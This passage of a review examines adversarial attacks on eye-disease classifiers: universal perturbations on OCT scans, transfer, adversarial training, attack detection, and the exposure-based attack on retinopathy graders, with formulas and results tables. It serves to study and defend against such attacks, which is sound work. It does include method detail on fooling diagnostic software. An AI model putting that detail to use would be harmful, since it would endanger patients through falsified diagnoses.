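| Inception ResNet V2 | 96.2% | 84.5% | 79% |
| VGG16 | 97.7% | 32.4% | 10% |
| VGG19 | 97.5% | 41.2% | 22% |
| DenseNet 121 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 22% |
| DenseNet 169 | 92.7% | 41.7% | 22% |

The attack succeeded in making all seven networks classify scans as choroidal neovascularization (CNV). It also made three of them classify scans as normal, but mostly failed to do so on the other four. One possible reason is that a fixed pattern can add disease-like features to every scan but can't erase fluid and drusen, which appear in different places in each scan. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each scan would not have this problem.

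The patterns hardly transferred to other architectures. Those computed on Inception V3 changed only about 2% of labels on the other networks, and the targeted ones did no better than chance. On everyday photographs, by contrast, some of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' patterns transferred well. Hirano and colleagues suggest that the small number of classes and the lack of colour may explain the difference. OCT classifiers may still be vulnerable to attackers without access to the model, since Yoo and Choi's perturbations, computed separately for each scan, did transfer to other networks.

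After five rounds of retraining on perturbed scans, a newly computed pattern changed 13.1% of Inception V3's labels, down from 70.2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean scans. The pattern still made the network misclassify about 40% of normal scans, mostly as diabetic oedema. Normal scans were a quarter of the test set, so they account for roughly three-quarters of the labels that still changed. Retraining also reduced the success rate of the attack that pushed scans towards the CNV label from about 95% to about 25%, the chance level.

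Hirano and colleagues call this task "referable diabetic retinopathy" classification, although two of its three disease classes concern macular degeneration. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski use the same name in their review. As a result, a literature search for attacks on macular degeneration classifiers could easily miss this experiment, which is one of the main ones.

### Attacks without medical images

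Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, tested whether keeping a hospital's scans private would stop attackers from computing a universal perturbation. They computed perturbations from 100,000 everyday photographs, converted to greyscale, instead of OCT scans. The attack used no medical data, but it was still white-box because it required the target model's parameters.

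With perturbations limited to about 20 steps out of 255, a pattern made from ImageNet photographs changed about 60% of Inception V3's labels, and one made from Open Images photographs changed about 40%. Patterns meant to make the classifier output CNV succeeded on nearly 100% of scans with Inception V3 and VGG16, but on only 35% to 50% with ResNet50. These perturbations are larger than the 16 steps that Kurakin and colleagues treated as slight noise, so an alert reader might notice them in a scan.

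Minagi and colleagues suspected that pretraining caused this vulnerability, because a network that starts from ImageNet may keep much of its old response to everyday images. They therefore trained another Inception V3 from random parameters. Patterns from everyday photographs were less effective against this network, though they still caused errors. Its accuracy on unaltered OCT scans was 95.3%, compared with 95.5% with pretraining, so the partial protection barely reduced accuracy on these scans, though training took longer.

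### Network size

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, asked whether medical classifiers are easy to attack because they are larger than they need to be. They compared a plain five-layer network with four ResNets of 8 to 50 layers, training each one ten times on different splits of the data. They attacked the networks with FGSM and 20 rounds of PGD, both aimed at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

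They conclude that when several ordinarily trained networks are about equally accurate, the simplest is the most robust, and they advise medical users who cannot build defences to choose it. They also tested ResNets after adversarial training. The results on the Kermany OCT scans are below, where ε is apparently in units of 1/255.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, FGSM, ε = 2 | Ordinary training, PGD, ε = 2 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, PGD, ε = 4 |
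|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 96.30% | 88.58% | 78.35% | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-8 | 95.53% | 63.85% | 55.85% | 78.12% | 47.28% |
| ResNet-20 | 95.03% | 63.00% | 35.23% | 71.01% | 62.56% |
| ResNet-32 | 95.07% | 67.88% | 37.98% | 62.77% | 57.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.20% | 68.65% | 36.13% | 88.67% | 67.95% |

With ordinary training, PGD damaged the five-layer network least and ResNet-8 second least, which is consistent with the conclusion. The pattern does not hold beyond 20 layers. The three larger ResNets are within 3 points of one another, which is less than the standard deviation of 8 to 12 points between training runs of the same network. Under FGSM, ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-8.

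It is also unclear what "simple" means here. The five-layer network is shallow but not small. It uses large filters and doubles their number at each layer, giving it about 8.5 million weights by calculation. It also lacks the skip connections that carry information past layers in a ResNet, and it shrinks the image after every layer. Any of these differences could explain its advantage.

Hirano and colleagues also thought shallow networks might be more robust, because the VGG networks in their experiments were relatively hard to attack. Their OCT results don't fit this idea well, because DenseNet 121 and DenseNet 169 are several times deeper than VGG19 but were equally resistant to the attack towards "normal".

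Adversarial training reversed the ranking of the networks on OCT scans. ResNet-50 became the best network both on clean scans and under attack, while ResNet-8 fell from 78.12% to 47.28% under PGD. The main conclusion of Rodriguez and colleagues covers only ordinary training, so their advice to choose a simple network should not be applied to a hospital that plans to use adversarial training. One plausible explanation for the reversal is that a network needs extra capacity to learn from attacked images as well as clean ones, as Mądry and colleagues argued. On chest X-rays and skin images, however, ResNet-8 was the most robust after adversarial training.

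Rodriguez and colleagues suggest a different rule for adversarially trained networks, that the network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust. On OCT scans, ResNet-50 fits this rule, but ResNet-8 came second on clean scans and last under attack. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 6.5 points and ResNet-32's by 32 points, which left ResNet-32 too inaccurate for clinical use.

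All these accuracies under attack probably overstate robustness, because the attacks aimed at the least likely class, which is usually harder to reach than just any wrong class. The 78.35% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the five-layer network's accuracy under changes of 2 steps.

### A claim of resistance based on four scans

Bhandari, Shahi and Neupane (2023), in *Evaluating Retinal Disease Diagnosis with an Interpretable Lightweight CNN Model*, built a network for the same four classes with five convolutional layers and 983,716 parameters, about a ninth as many parameters as the five-layer network above. Its average test accuracy was 94.29%. The paper's full title describes the model as "Resistant to Adversarial Attacks".

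Bhandari and colleagues' evidence is one example scan per class, attacked with a single FGSM step. At ε = 0.1, the network still classified the drusen and CNV scans correctly, but it labelled the normal scan as drusen and the diabetic oedema scan as CNV. The researchers report that all four classes remained stable at smaller ε. They do not report test-set accuracy under attack.

Pixel values in this experiment run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255. If the network withstood every smaller change, it would be far more robust than any that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, since an FGSM change of only 2 steps reduced their five-layer network to 88.58%. Four scans are too few to show this, because a network that misread 30% of attacked scans would still have about a one in four chance of getting four randomly chosen scans right. The test also leaves out PGD, which did more damage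 than FGSM to every ordinarily trained network in the Rodriguez experiment.

### Macular degeneration in fundus photographs

None of these OCT experiments shows how a classifier would behave on fundus photographs, where drusen appear as pale spots seen from above instead of bumps beneath the retina. White-box attacks would very probably work on these photographs too, since they have succeeded on retinopathy classifiers that use them and nothing about drusen suggests that a network trained to detect them would be immune. The perturbation size needed, and whether the perturbation transfers, could well differ from the retinopathy case, because drusen are often bigger than microaneurysms and a classifier has to separate them from exudates, which are also pale.

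Research on adversarial attacks is at an early stage even for OCT. *Comprehensive Survey of OCT-Based Disorders Diagnosis* (2025) lists robustness against such attacks as a task for future research.

### Glaucoma

*AI-Driven Approaches for Glaucoma Detection* (Hagiwara, Ciora and colleagues, 2024) reviews AI systems that help doctors diagnose glaucoma early. Few studies test attacks on glaucoma software, though, and many of those target software that outlines the optic disc rather than diagnostic software.

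An attack can fool a classifier that reads the whole photograph by pushing its score across a threshold. Other software outlines the disc and cup and calculates the cup-to-disc ratio, usually the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc. A high ratio suggests glaucoma, so an attack can change the result by moving the outlines. For example, if the disc is 200 pixels high and the cup is 100, the ratio is 0.5. Moving the cup's outline outwards by 15 pixels at the top and bottom raises the ratio to 0.65, which many doctors would want to investigate. A doctor who sees the outline drawn on the photograph may notice that it is wrong, but can't make this check when the software gives only a score.

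*Adversarial training and deep k-nearest neighbors improves adversarial defense* (Riza Rizky and Suyanto, 2022) reports that combining adversarial training with deep k-nearest neighbours makes a network that grades the severity of glaucoma more robust. Deep k-nearest neighbours compares a new image with the training images at several of the network's layers and looks at the labels of the most similar ones. If the network's final answer is "healthy" but the image's nearest neighbours at earlier layers mostly show glaucoma, the answer is suspect.

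Combining adversarial training with the neighbour check makes sense, because the training should stop small perturbations from moving an image so far from its true neighbours. The defence is harder to maintain against an attacker who knows about the check and designs the perturbation to move the image towards healthy examples at every layer, as well as to change the final answer. For a severity grader, the size of the error also matters. Calling severe glaucoma healthy is worse than calling it moderate, because the patient could lose their sight, but plain accuracy counts the two errors equally.

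Glaucoma researchers have also used adversarial examples to help reveal what a network has learned. *Explaining the Rationale of Deep Learning Glaucoma Decisions with Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a method that alters an image so that it gains or loses signs of disease, then shows doctors what changed. If the altered image has a visibly larger optic cup, for example, the network probably relies on the cup, as a doctor would. An attacker wants to reverse the diagnosis without making a change the doctor can see, so the method doesn't measure how easily someone could fool the network.

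### Cataract

Attack research mostly relies on public datasets, which makes cataract classifiers difficult to study. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list four private cataract datasets, all of slit-lamp or similar photographs of the lens, and two public ones, both of fundus photographs. The largest private set has 5,378 slit-lamp photographs. An outside researcher who wanted to attack a slit-lamp classifier would first have to find images to train it on.

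Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe four specialised attacks on eye images, none of which targets a cataract classifier. Their altered photograph of a cataract illustrates what an attack could do and does not come from an experiment.

A classifier can be highly accurate on clean images and still be vulnerable to attack. Abbaszadeh Bavil Soflaei and SamadZamini, whose best network reached 98.58% accuracy on fundus photographs, say that cataract is easier to detect than retinopathy because the haze is so visible. They leave better robustness to future work. Yoo and Choi's OCT classifier was even more accurate, but a single FGSM step made it misclassify most scans.

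Cataract differs from the other diseases because its sign in a fundus photograph is blur. If someone blurs a sharp photograph of a healthy eye until the small vessels are indistinct, it becomes a grade 1 photograph on the fundus scale that Zhang and colleagues describe. A classifier that reports cataract has classified the photograph correctly but misdiagnosed the patient, and a doctor with only the photograph would make the same mistake. The blurred photograph is not an adversarial example by the usual definition, because people no longer see the same content, but it causes the same false alarm for the patient.

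The usual perturbation limit is also a poor measure of blur. At the edge of a dark vessel, even mild blur can change a pixel value by dozens of steps, so a test with ε = 2/255 or 8/255 excludes it. A cataract classifier could pass such a test and still be fooled by someone who blurs a photograph in an ordinary photo editor. Making a hazy photograph pass as normal is harder with visible edits, because sharpening can restore some contrast but can't recover vessels that the haze has hidden. A fine perturbation might not need to recover them. Abbaszadeh Bavil Soflaei and SamadZamini's heat maps for normal photographs showed that the networks concentrated on areas full of blood vessels. A pattern that produced the same response as crisp vessels could perhaps make a hazy photograph pass as normal, but this is only a hypothesis.

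The closest experiment, in *FGR-Net* (2024), used a targeted PGD attack against a gradability classifier, which decides whether a fundus photograph is good enough to use. The attack reversed the classifier's output on two example photographs. It ran for 20 rounds with a perturbation limit of 0.13, or about 33 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The altered photographs were generally brighter, and the changes suggested that the network relied on brightness and on the blood vessels. A cataract classifier has to use much the same evidence. With only two photographs and such a large limit, the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

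Common defences could also make cataract classifiers less accurate. Some filter an image before classification to remove fine adversarial noise, but this also blurs the small vessels, and blurred small vessels are the first sign of cataract on the fundus scale. Training on artificially blurred photographs is a sensible way to prepare a retinopathy classifier for bad cameras, but it would train a cataract classifier to ignore blur, its main evidence of disease. Any such defence needs a separate check for false alarms in healthy eyes and missed cases of mild cataract.

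Slit-lamp photographs avoid most of this confusion because they show the lens directly, but grading them can depend on colour. The Oxford grading system, one of several that Zhang and colleagues describe, grades clouding in the centre of the lens from no detectable yellow, through orange and reddish brown, to blackish brown. A slight colour shift across the whole photograph could change the grade, whether it came from an attacker or the camera. Some systems also use decimal grades. If a clinic referred patients at grade 3, an attack could trigger a referral by moving a lens from 2.9 to 3.1, without having to move it all the way from "healthy" to "cataract".

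## Experiments on why small changes alter a diagnosis

The linear example applies to every kind of image, so it doesn't explain why a fundus photograph would need a smaller change to be misclassified than a photograph of a dog. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) reported this difference in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* and proposed two causes.

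### Fundus photographs and everyday photographs

Ma's team attacked three medical classifiers, each with two classes. One detected referable diabetic retinopathy, one a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and one melanoma in skin images. All three were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The team trained the retinopathy network on 75,397 of the Kaggle photographs and ran four white-box attacks on another 10,644, with perturbation limits from 0.2/255 to 5/255.

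In experiments by Ma and colleagues, a single FGSM step at ε = 1/255 cut the retinopathy network's accuracy from 91.03% to 1.15%. The Carlini–Wagner attack cut it to 0.04%, and BIM and PGD cut it to zero. The skin classifier was still 29.98% accurate under FGSM, so medical images are not all equally vulnerable, but the three stronger attacks left it below 0.5%. Ma and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1. If they also measured ε on that scale, 1/255 is half a brightness step.

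The comparison is well supported for medical images but not for everyday photographs. Ma and colleagues relied on Kurakin and colleagues' finding that attacks on ImageNet photographs often need ε above 8/255, and did not attack any such photographs themselves. That finding is for targeted attacks, which must make the classifier output one chosen label out of 1,000. The medical attacks had an easier task because they were untargeted and involved only two classes, so any error counted as a success.

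A fairer comparison uses Kurakin and colleagues' untargeted results. Their FGSM attack roughly halved an ImageNet network's accuracy at a perturbation limit of 2/255, while FGSM at half that limit or less reduced the retinopathy network's accuracy to almost zero. Some gap probably remains, but it is smaller than the cited figure suggests, and the two experiments used different networks.

The number of classes might explain what is left, but Ma and colleagues tested its effect only on chest X-rays, by adding a third and a fourth diagnosis. At ε = 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM was 16.26% with two classes, 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 93.99% with two classes to 84.26% with four, but this explains little of the drop under attack, because the two-class network kept about 17% of its clean accuracy and the four-class network kept under 4%. PGD showed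 the same trend, although the Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly less effective with three classes than with two.

More classes thus made untargeted attacks easier, presumably because more wrong answers were within reach. On that evidence, ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, should be easier to attack than a two-class retinopathy task, so the number of classes cannot explain why untargeted attacks would work better on the retinopathy task. For targeted attacks, it can explain much of the difference, because each extra class adds another label that the attacker doesn't want.

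Differences in training are harder to rule out. The medical networks started from ImageNet parameters and were then trained on their images for 300 passes to make a single yes-or-no distinction, whereas an ImageNet network is trained to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object. Long training on a narrow task could make a network extremely confident and its output very sensitive to small changes in an image, whatever the images look like. Ma and colleagues used the same training method throughout, so they could not separate its effect from that of the images. A comparison with Finlayson and colleagues' network hints that such details matter. That network had the same architecture, nearly the same photographs and the same 91.0% accuracy, but its AUC was 0.910, against 0.819 for Ma's.

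### Texture and network size

The first proposed cause is the fine texture of medical images. Ma and colleagues drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would affect the loss most. In some medical images, the marked areas were much larger than in everyday photographs and extended well beyond the regions relevant to the diagnosis.

This fits the linear example, because moderate gradients over a whole retina can add up to more than strong gradients around one object. But the maps came from a handful of example images, and a saliency map mainly shows where the gradients are large compared with the rest of the same image, while the attack depends on their total. Adding up the gradients in each of thousands of fundus and everyday photographs would test the idea directly. The researchers call texture a partial answer, since many everyday photographs also have complex textures.

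They put more weight on the second cause, that networks designed for ImageNet are too large for medical tasks, and offer two observations in support. In a middle layer of the network, medical images produced much simpler patterns of activity than everyday photographs did. They also plotted the loss around individual images, moving up to 8/255 in two adversarial directions. The loss rose steeply for medical images and stayed fairly flat for everyday ones.

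The steep loss was measured, at least for the plotted images, but its link to network size is a conjecture because every network in the paper was a ResNet-50. The plots also come close to restating the problem. An attack works by raising the loss, so an image that needs only a tiny perturbation will have a steep loss nearby, whatever the cause. Rodriguez and colleagues later varied network size and got mixed results on OCT scans. For fundus photographs, network size remains a plausible cause that none of these experiments has isolated.

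### Detecting attacked images

Ma and colleagues were also surprised to find that attacked medical images were easy to detect. Their detectors examine the classifier's internal activity as it processes an image. The simplest learns to tell clean images from attacked ones using the output of the second-to-last layer. Another, kernel density, measures how closely the activity for an image resembles that for training images from the same class.

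On fundus photographs, the kernel density detector separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 100% against all four attacks, and the detector that used the second-last layer scored at least 99.97%. A third method, based on the distances to an image's nearest neighbours in each layer, scored 94% to 99.6% on fundus photographs, but only 65% against FGSM on skin images. According to the paper, good detectors often score below 80% against some of these attacks on everyday photographs.

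The proposed explanation is that the perturbations affect wide areas outside the lesions. In the example images, heat maps showed the classifier's focus shifting from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. A clean medical image activates only a small part of the deeper layers, so activity elsewhere stands out.

Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD images recognised every other attack with an AUC of 100%. This result is less reliable than the main results because the researchers trained and tested on versions of the same photographs, so the training data already included the clean originals of the test images. The main results used separate photographs for testing.

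If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean photographs, and somebody had tampered with one photograph in 10,000, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. The attacks in the experiment targeted only the classifier. Ma and colleagues predicted that perturbations concentrated on diseased areas might also fool the detector. Later work weakened the finding by showing that attacks designed to evade such detectors can succeed.

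### Images that gain or lose disease

To explain what a classifier responds to, researchers can also deliberately change the signs of disease in an image. An attack, as *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) defines it, aims instead to leave those signs unchanged.

*Explaining the Rationale of Deep Learning Glaucoma Decisions with Adversarial Examples* tested whether doctors find adversarially altered images useful for explaining a network's decisions. Researchers in Seoul trained networks on 6,430 fundus photographs to recognise referable glaucoma and three of its signs: an enlarged cup, a narrowed rim around the cup, and gaps in the layer of nerve fibres. Glaucoma specialists rated explanations for 400 eyes on a scale up to 5. The altered images averaged 3.94 for showing where the network had found its evidence, compared with 2.55 for conventional heat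 maps. They averaged 3.97 for showing why the network had reached its decision, compared with 2.10 for the heat maps.

The ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, not how accurate they are. Specialists expect a larger cup in glaucoma, so an image in which the cup grows will seem sensible to them even if the network also uses something the image doesn't show. Even a clear picture of its reasoning would not make the network for nerve fibre gaps a good classifier, because it found only 55% of cases at a specificity of 90%.

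Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. A counterfactual here is a picture of how the same eye might look with a different diagnosis. To make one, they added noise to a photograph, then ran a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushed the image towards the chosen diagnosis, and a penalty kept it close to the original.

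Healthy photographs altered to show retinopathy using an ordinary classifier often looked much the same as before, with barely noticeable lesions, while those altered using an adversarially trained classifier gained clear microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. The ordinary classifier's answer can evidently change without the photograph showing anything a doctor would call disease, and attackers exploit this. The difference between the classifiers was smaller when diseased photographs were altered to look healthy, because the diffusion model removed lesions well even with the ordinary classifier.

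The adversarially trained classifier was less accurate on clean images. For referable retinopathy, overall accuracy fell only from 92.39% to 90.03%, but about 90% of the test photographs showed no referable disease, so overall accuracy depends little on how well the classifier detects it. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 80.67% to 74.35%. These figures and the number of photographs in each class imply that sensitivity fell from about 66% to about 55%, while specificity hardly changed.

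To keep the better classifier and still get visible lesions, Ilanchezian and colleagues used the adversarially trained network's gradient, but rotated it where necessary to within 30 degrees of the ordinary network's. Each step therefore still pushed the ordinary classifier towards the new diagnosis. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then tried to pick the generated fundus photograph out of sets of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Generated OCT scans were easier to spot, and the ophthalmologists beat chance in every class.

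It is unclear how much this reveals about the classifiers, because the lesions look realistic largely as a result of the diffusion model's training on real retinas. The adversarially trained network is also separate from the ordinary one and may respond to different features. There is some doubt, too, about how robust the fundus version was. As printed, its training allowed perturbations with a straight-line (L2) length of only 0.01, which is less than a hundredth of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over the photograph. The network started from ImageNet parameters already trained for robustness, and much of its behaviour may come from them.

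The PGD experiment on the gradability classifier *FGR-Net* used no diffusion model to make the changes look natural. PGD added small blood vessels that the eye did not have when the target was "ungradable", and wider vessels in more specific places when the target was "gradable". It left the optic disc mostly unchanged in the photograph that was originally ungradable, although a doctor judging the photograph's quality would look there.

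PGD also lightened the black border around the retina, which the researchers took as a sign that the network is biased toward a brighter background. But the border may have lightened only because black pixels can't get any darker. If the software kept pixel values within the normal range, any change to the border would have to lighten it. A control with a mid-grey border would show which explanation is right.

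### Painting over lesions and changing the background

The most direct test of whether a model needs the lesions is to remove them. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* did this in an August 2026 experiment on RETFound. The researchers used 381 good-quality photographs from the public FIVES dataset: 168 of healthy eyes, 130 of eyes with diabetic retinopathy and 83 of eyes with glaucoma. They left RETFound's parameters unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output.

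The healthy photographs had a slightly larger circle of visible retina than the diseased ones, with a radius of about 990 to 996 pixels compared with 975 to 985, probably because of the camera or the processing rather than the eyes. Trimming all the photographs to their common area reduced RETFound's accuracy from 92.7% to 80.6% and that of three networks pretrained on ImageNet by 6 to 7.4 points each.

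They then altered the trimmed photographs in several ways, always leaving the vessels, the tissue next to them and the optic disc unchanged.

| Change to the trimmed photographs | RETFound's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.6% |
| Detected lesions painted over | 80.3% |
| Background contrast reduced | 76.3% |
| Background brightness standardised | 76.0% |
| Background colour standardised | 72.5% |
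| All three background changes | 68.2% |

Painting over the lesions reduced the number of photographs that RETFound classified correctly by about one out of 381. Among the 130 eyes with retinopathy, the share it recognised fell from 83.8% to 83.1%, a difference of one eye.

The software may have missed some lesions, and the researchers warn that the painted areas may also have kept traces of the disease in their texture or surroundings. Changing the background doesn't isolate the camera's effect either, because the background contains real disease as well as lighting and pigmentation. For example, reducing its contrast also makes any haemorrhage there fainter.

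A different experiment with the same painting software had the opposite result. *TWLR* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) painted over the regions that most influenced a retinopathy-grading model's output, graded the new image, and repeated this up to ten times. By the end, 76.9% of the more severe cases in one dataset and 73.2% in another had dropped to grade 0 or 1.

Luo and colleagues showed that removing the regions their grader relied on changes its answer, but not that those regions mattered because of the lesions in them. The painted regions eventually covered most of the lesions but matched experts' outlines very poorly. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, overlap was below 10% for every type of lesion, so the software must have painted over a lot of healthy tissue too. The procedure also targets whatever supports the current grade and stops when the grade is low enough, so it resembles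 an adversarial attack.

### Unseen signs of disease or traces of the camera

If a classifier responds to something other than the lesions, it may be using a real sign of disease that people don't notice, or an artifact of how the photograph was taken.

There is some evidence that patterns doctors do not normally measure carry information about disease. The researchers who tested RETFound also built a classifier that needs no list of lesions and uses only measurements of the vessels and the tissue beside them, such as width, branching and colour. With vessels outlined by experts, it classified 76.6% of the FIVES photographs correctly, not far below RETFound. They then trained a version without the colour measurements on FIVES and tested it on a second dataset of 45 photographs. It classified 73.3% correctly, where guessing would give 33%, so at least some of the information is still useful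 on a different dataset.

With the simple classifier trained on FIVES, RETFound scored 33.3% on the second dataset, no better than giving every photograph the same diagnosis. The three ImageNet networks did about as badly. The test was small, with only 45 photographs, and the researchers point out that training on several cameras or adapting the models more fully might help. Still, this result and the 12 points RETFound lost when they trimmed the edges are fairly strong evidence that much of its success on FIVES came from how the photographs were made.

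Something similar may happen with OCT. Ilanchezian and colleagues speculate that, because the Kermany scans mostly show advanced disease, a classifier could rely on texture and ignore subtler signs such as retinal thickness. They suggest this to explain why their artificial healthy scans had the right texture but the wrong thickness.

Both explanations are probably partly true, in proportions that differ between datasets. For FIVES, the evidence for traces of the camera is stronger. But this doesn't prove that invisible attacks work through the same features. Trimming a photograph or evening out its colour is a large, visible change, and a perturbation of one step in 255 might act on something else. If reliance on features other than lesions were the main weakness, software built from lesion detectors should be harder to attack. Shah and colleagues' comparison suggests that it is, but they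 only used an attack made for another kind of model.

In Ilanchezian and colleagues' experiment, the adversarially trained network missed more disease than the ordinary one when tested on photographs from the same screening programme that supplied most of the training data. If the ordinary network did better because it relied on real signs of disease, making a classifier robust would mean that some patients who need a referral don't get one. But if it relied on quirks of that programme's cameras, its advantage would disappear in another clinic, and robustness would do much less harm than the experiment suggests. Testing both networks on photographs from a different programme would help show which explanation is right.

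## Attacks designed for eye images

FGSM, PGD and most of the other attacks described so far work the same way on retinal images as on photographs of everyday objects. They treat the image as a grid of numbers and limit only the size of the change. An ophthalmic-specific attack also uses knowledge of the eye, the camera or the disease. An attacker could use that knowledge to disguise the change as an ordinary image fault, or to put the change where it most affects the classifier's output.

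### Three tests

Three tests help distinguish attacks designed for eye images from general attacks applied to them. An attack passes the image-formation test if its changes follow the way a camera or scanner produces the picture. For instance, a fundus camera can overexpose half of the retina, and an OCT scanner leaves a grainy interference pattern called speckle. An attack passes the anatomy test if it makes use of structures in the eye, such as the vessels, optic disc or lesions. It passes the plausibility test if ophthalmologists have looked at the altered images and judged that they could be real.

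An attack can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a smooth change in brightness requires no knowledge of where the lesions are, and a perturbation confined to the lesions may not resemble anything a camera would produce. Plausibility matters mainly for visible attacks. It doesn't by itself make an attack specific to eyes, because an ordinary PGD perturbation of 1/255 would probably pass that test too.

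The kind of image also matters. The attack in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, by Lal and colleagues, adds speckle noise to fundus photographs, but this noise normally occurs in ultrasound and OCT images.

### How the exposure attack works

Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, attacked AI models that grade diabetic retinopathy by changing the brightness of different parts of a fundus photograph. Uneven exposure is common in these photographs because light must enter and leave through the pupil and also reflects around the curved inside of the eye. (The figures here come from the 2020 version of the paper. A later revision added "Grading" to the title.)

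The simplest form of the attack multiplies the photograph x by an exposure map E, which has one value for every pixel:

xᵉ = x ⊙ E

The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel is multiplied by its own value in the map. A value of 1 leaves the pixel alone, 1.2 makes it 20% brighter and 0.8 makes it 20% darker. The attacker looks for the map that does the most damage:

maximise L(θ, x ⊙ E, y) over E, subject to ‖E − 1‖ₚ < ε

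L is the loss, as in FGSM, and the condition keeps the map close to 1. ε now limits the proportional change in a pixel's brightness rather than the number of brightness steps. If every value in the map must stay within 0.1 of 1, a pixel at 200 can change by up to 20 steps, but a pixel at 20 can change by only 2. A black pixel stays black whatever the map's value, so this attack can't lighten the black border around the retina, whereas PGD did so in the *FGR-Net* experiment.

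This version produces something that looks like noise, because nothing in the formula makes neighbouring values of the map similar. If the gradient points towards brightening one pixel and darkening the next, the map does both. In a real photograph, exposure varies gradually from one area to another.

To get a smoother result, Cheng and colleagues borrowed a technique called exposure bracketing, in which a photographer takes the same picture at several exposures. They made brighter and darker copies of the photograph:

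xᵢ = x · 2^eᵢ

Each whole step in e doubles or halves the brightness. Take a pixel with a value of 80 and three copies with e = −1, 0 and +1. The pixel's values in the copies are 40, 80 and 160. If the attack gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the blended value is:

0.2 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 160 = 96

The pixel is now 20% brighter. The weights have to add up to 1, so giving the bright copy more weight means giving the others less.

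Blending pixel by pixel in this way amounts to making an exposure map, here with a value of 1.2, and it brings the noise back. Cheng and colleagues therefore blended the copies in a Laplacian pyramid. Software builds one by repeatedly blurring and shrinking a photograph and storing what each blur removed. The finest level holds edges and small dots, and the coarsest holds broad areas of light and dark. Enlarging the levels and adding them together rebuilds the photograph.

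The attack chooses separate weights Wᵢˡ for each copy i at each level l. With P⁻¹ standing for the rebuilding step, the objective becomes:

maximise L(θ, P⁻¹({Σᵢ Wᵢˡ ⊙ xᵢˡ}), y) over W, subject to Σᵢ Wᵢˡ = 1 at every level

The pyramid suppresses noise because its fine levels contain values close to zero wherever the retina is smooth, and multiplying those values by 1.2 or 0.8 hardly changes them. The attack can therefore strengthen or weaken detail already in the photograph but add very little where there was none. A change at the coarsest level spreads over a wider area when the software enlarges that level, much as a change in lighting would.

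The smooth version rarely fooled networks other than the one it was computed on. Cheng and colleagues suspected that pixel weights were too simple to produce the complex patterns this requires, so they replaced each weight with a kernel, a small grid of weights. A 3-by-3 kernel computes each new value from a pixel and its eight neighbours. With three copies, the attack can adjust 27 numbers instead of three for each pixel at each level. It starts with kernels that leave the photograph unchanged, then repeatedly moves every number by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, as PGD does with pixels.

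But a kernel can also blur or sharpen fine detail, which a brighter flash can't do. The case for passing the image-formation test is therefore stronger for the smooth version with pixel weights than for the kernel version that replaced it.

Even the smooth version imitates cameras in general. Cheng and colleagues attribute uneven exposure to the pupil and the shape of the eye, but their formulas include neither, and the attack can brighten any area that helps fool the classifier. A stricter version would allow only patterns with real causes, such as a dark crescent from a badly aligned camera. The attacker would have fewer options, and the results would better reflect what could happen in a clinic.

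### Results of the exposure attack

Cheng and colleagues pretrained three networks, ResNet50, MobileNet and EfficientNet, on ImageNet and then trained them to grade EyePACS photographs from 0 to 4. In white-box attacks, the smooth version succeeded on 98.1% to 99.7% of photographs and the kernel version on 99.6% to 100%.

The transfer results differ far more. The table below compares the two versions with blending that uses no pyramid, which amounts to the plain exposure map, and with the best of six standard attacks. The six were FGSM, its repeated form BIM, BIM with momentum, and a version of each designed to transfer better, all with a perturbation limit of 32/255.

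| Computed on | Tested on | No pyramid, pixel weights | Pyramid, pixel weights | Pyramid, kernels | Best standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MobileNet | 45.2% | 9.5% | 84.6% | 62.9% |
| ResNet50 | EfficientNet | 45.7% | 10.9% | 81.8% | 20.9% |
| MobileNet | ResNet50 | 46.2% | 7.8% | 37.0% | 47.4% |
| MobileNet | EfficientNet | 65.7% | 8.1% | 82.9% | 21.6% |
| EfficientNet | ResNet50 | 64.0% | 9.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
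| EfficientNet | MobileNet | 80.9% | 8.7% | 47.1% | 32.2% |

The kernel version beat every standard attack in four of the six cases. In the other two, where the target was ResNet50, plain BIM did better.

In Cheng and colleagues' own results, the simple exposure map transferred almost as well as the kernel version, although they write that it can hardly transfer. Averaged over the six cases, the simple map, which has no pyramid, succeeded 58.0% of the time and the kernel version 59.7%. Adding the pyramid made the image smoother but nearly eliminated transfer, and adding the kernels restored the average to about its earlier level. Compared with the simple map, the kernel version produced a less noisy image and transferred better in three cases and worse in the other three.

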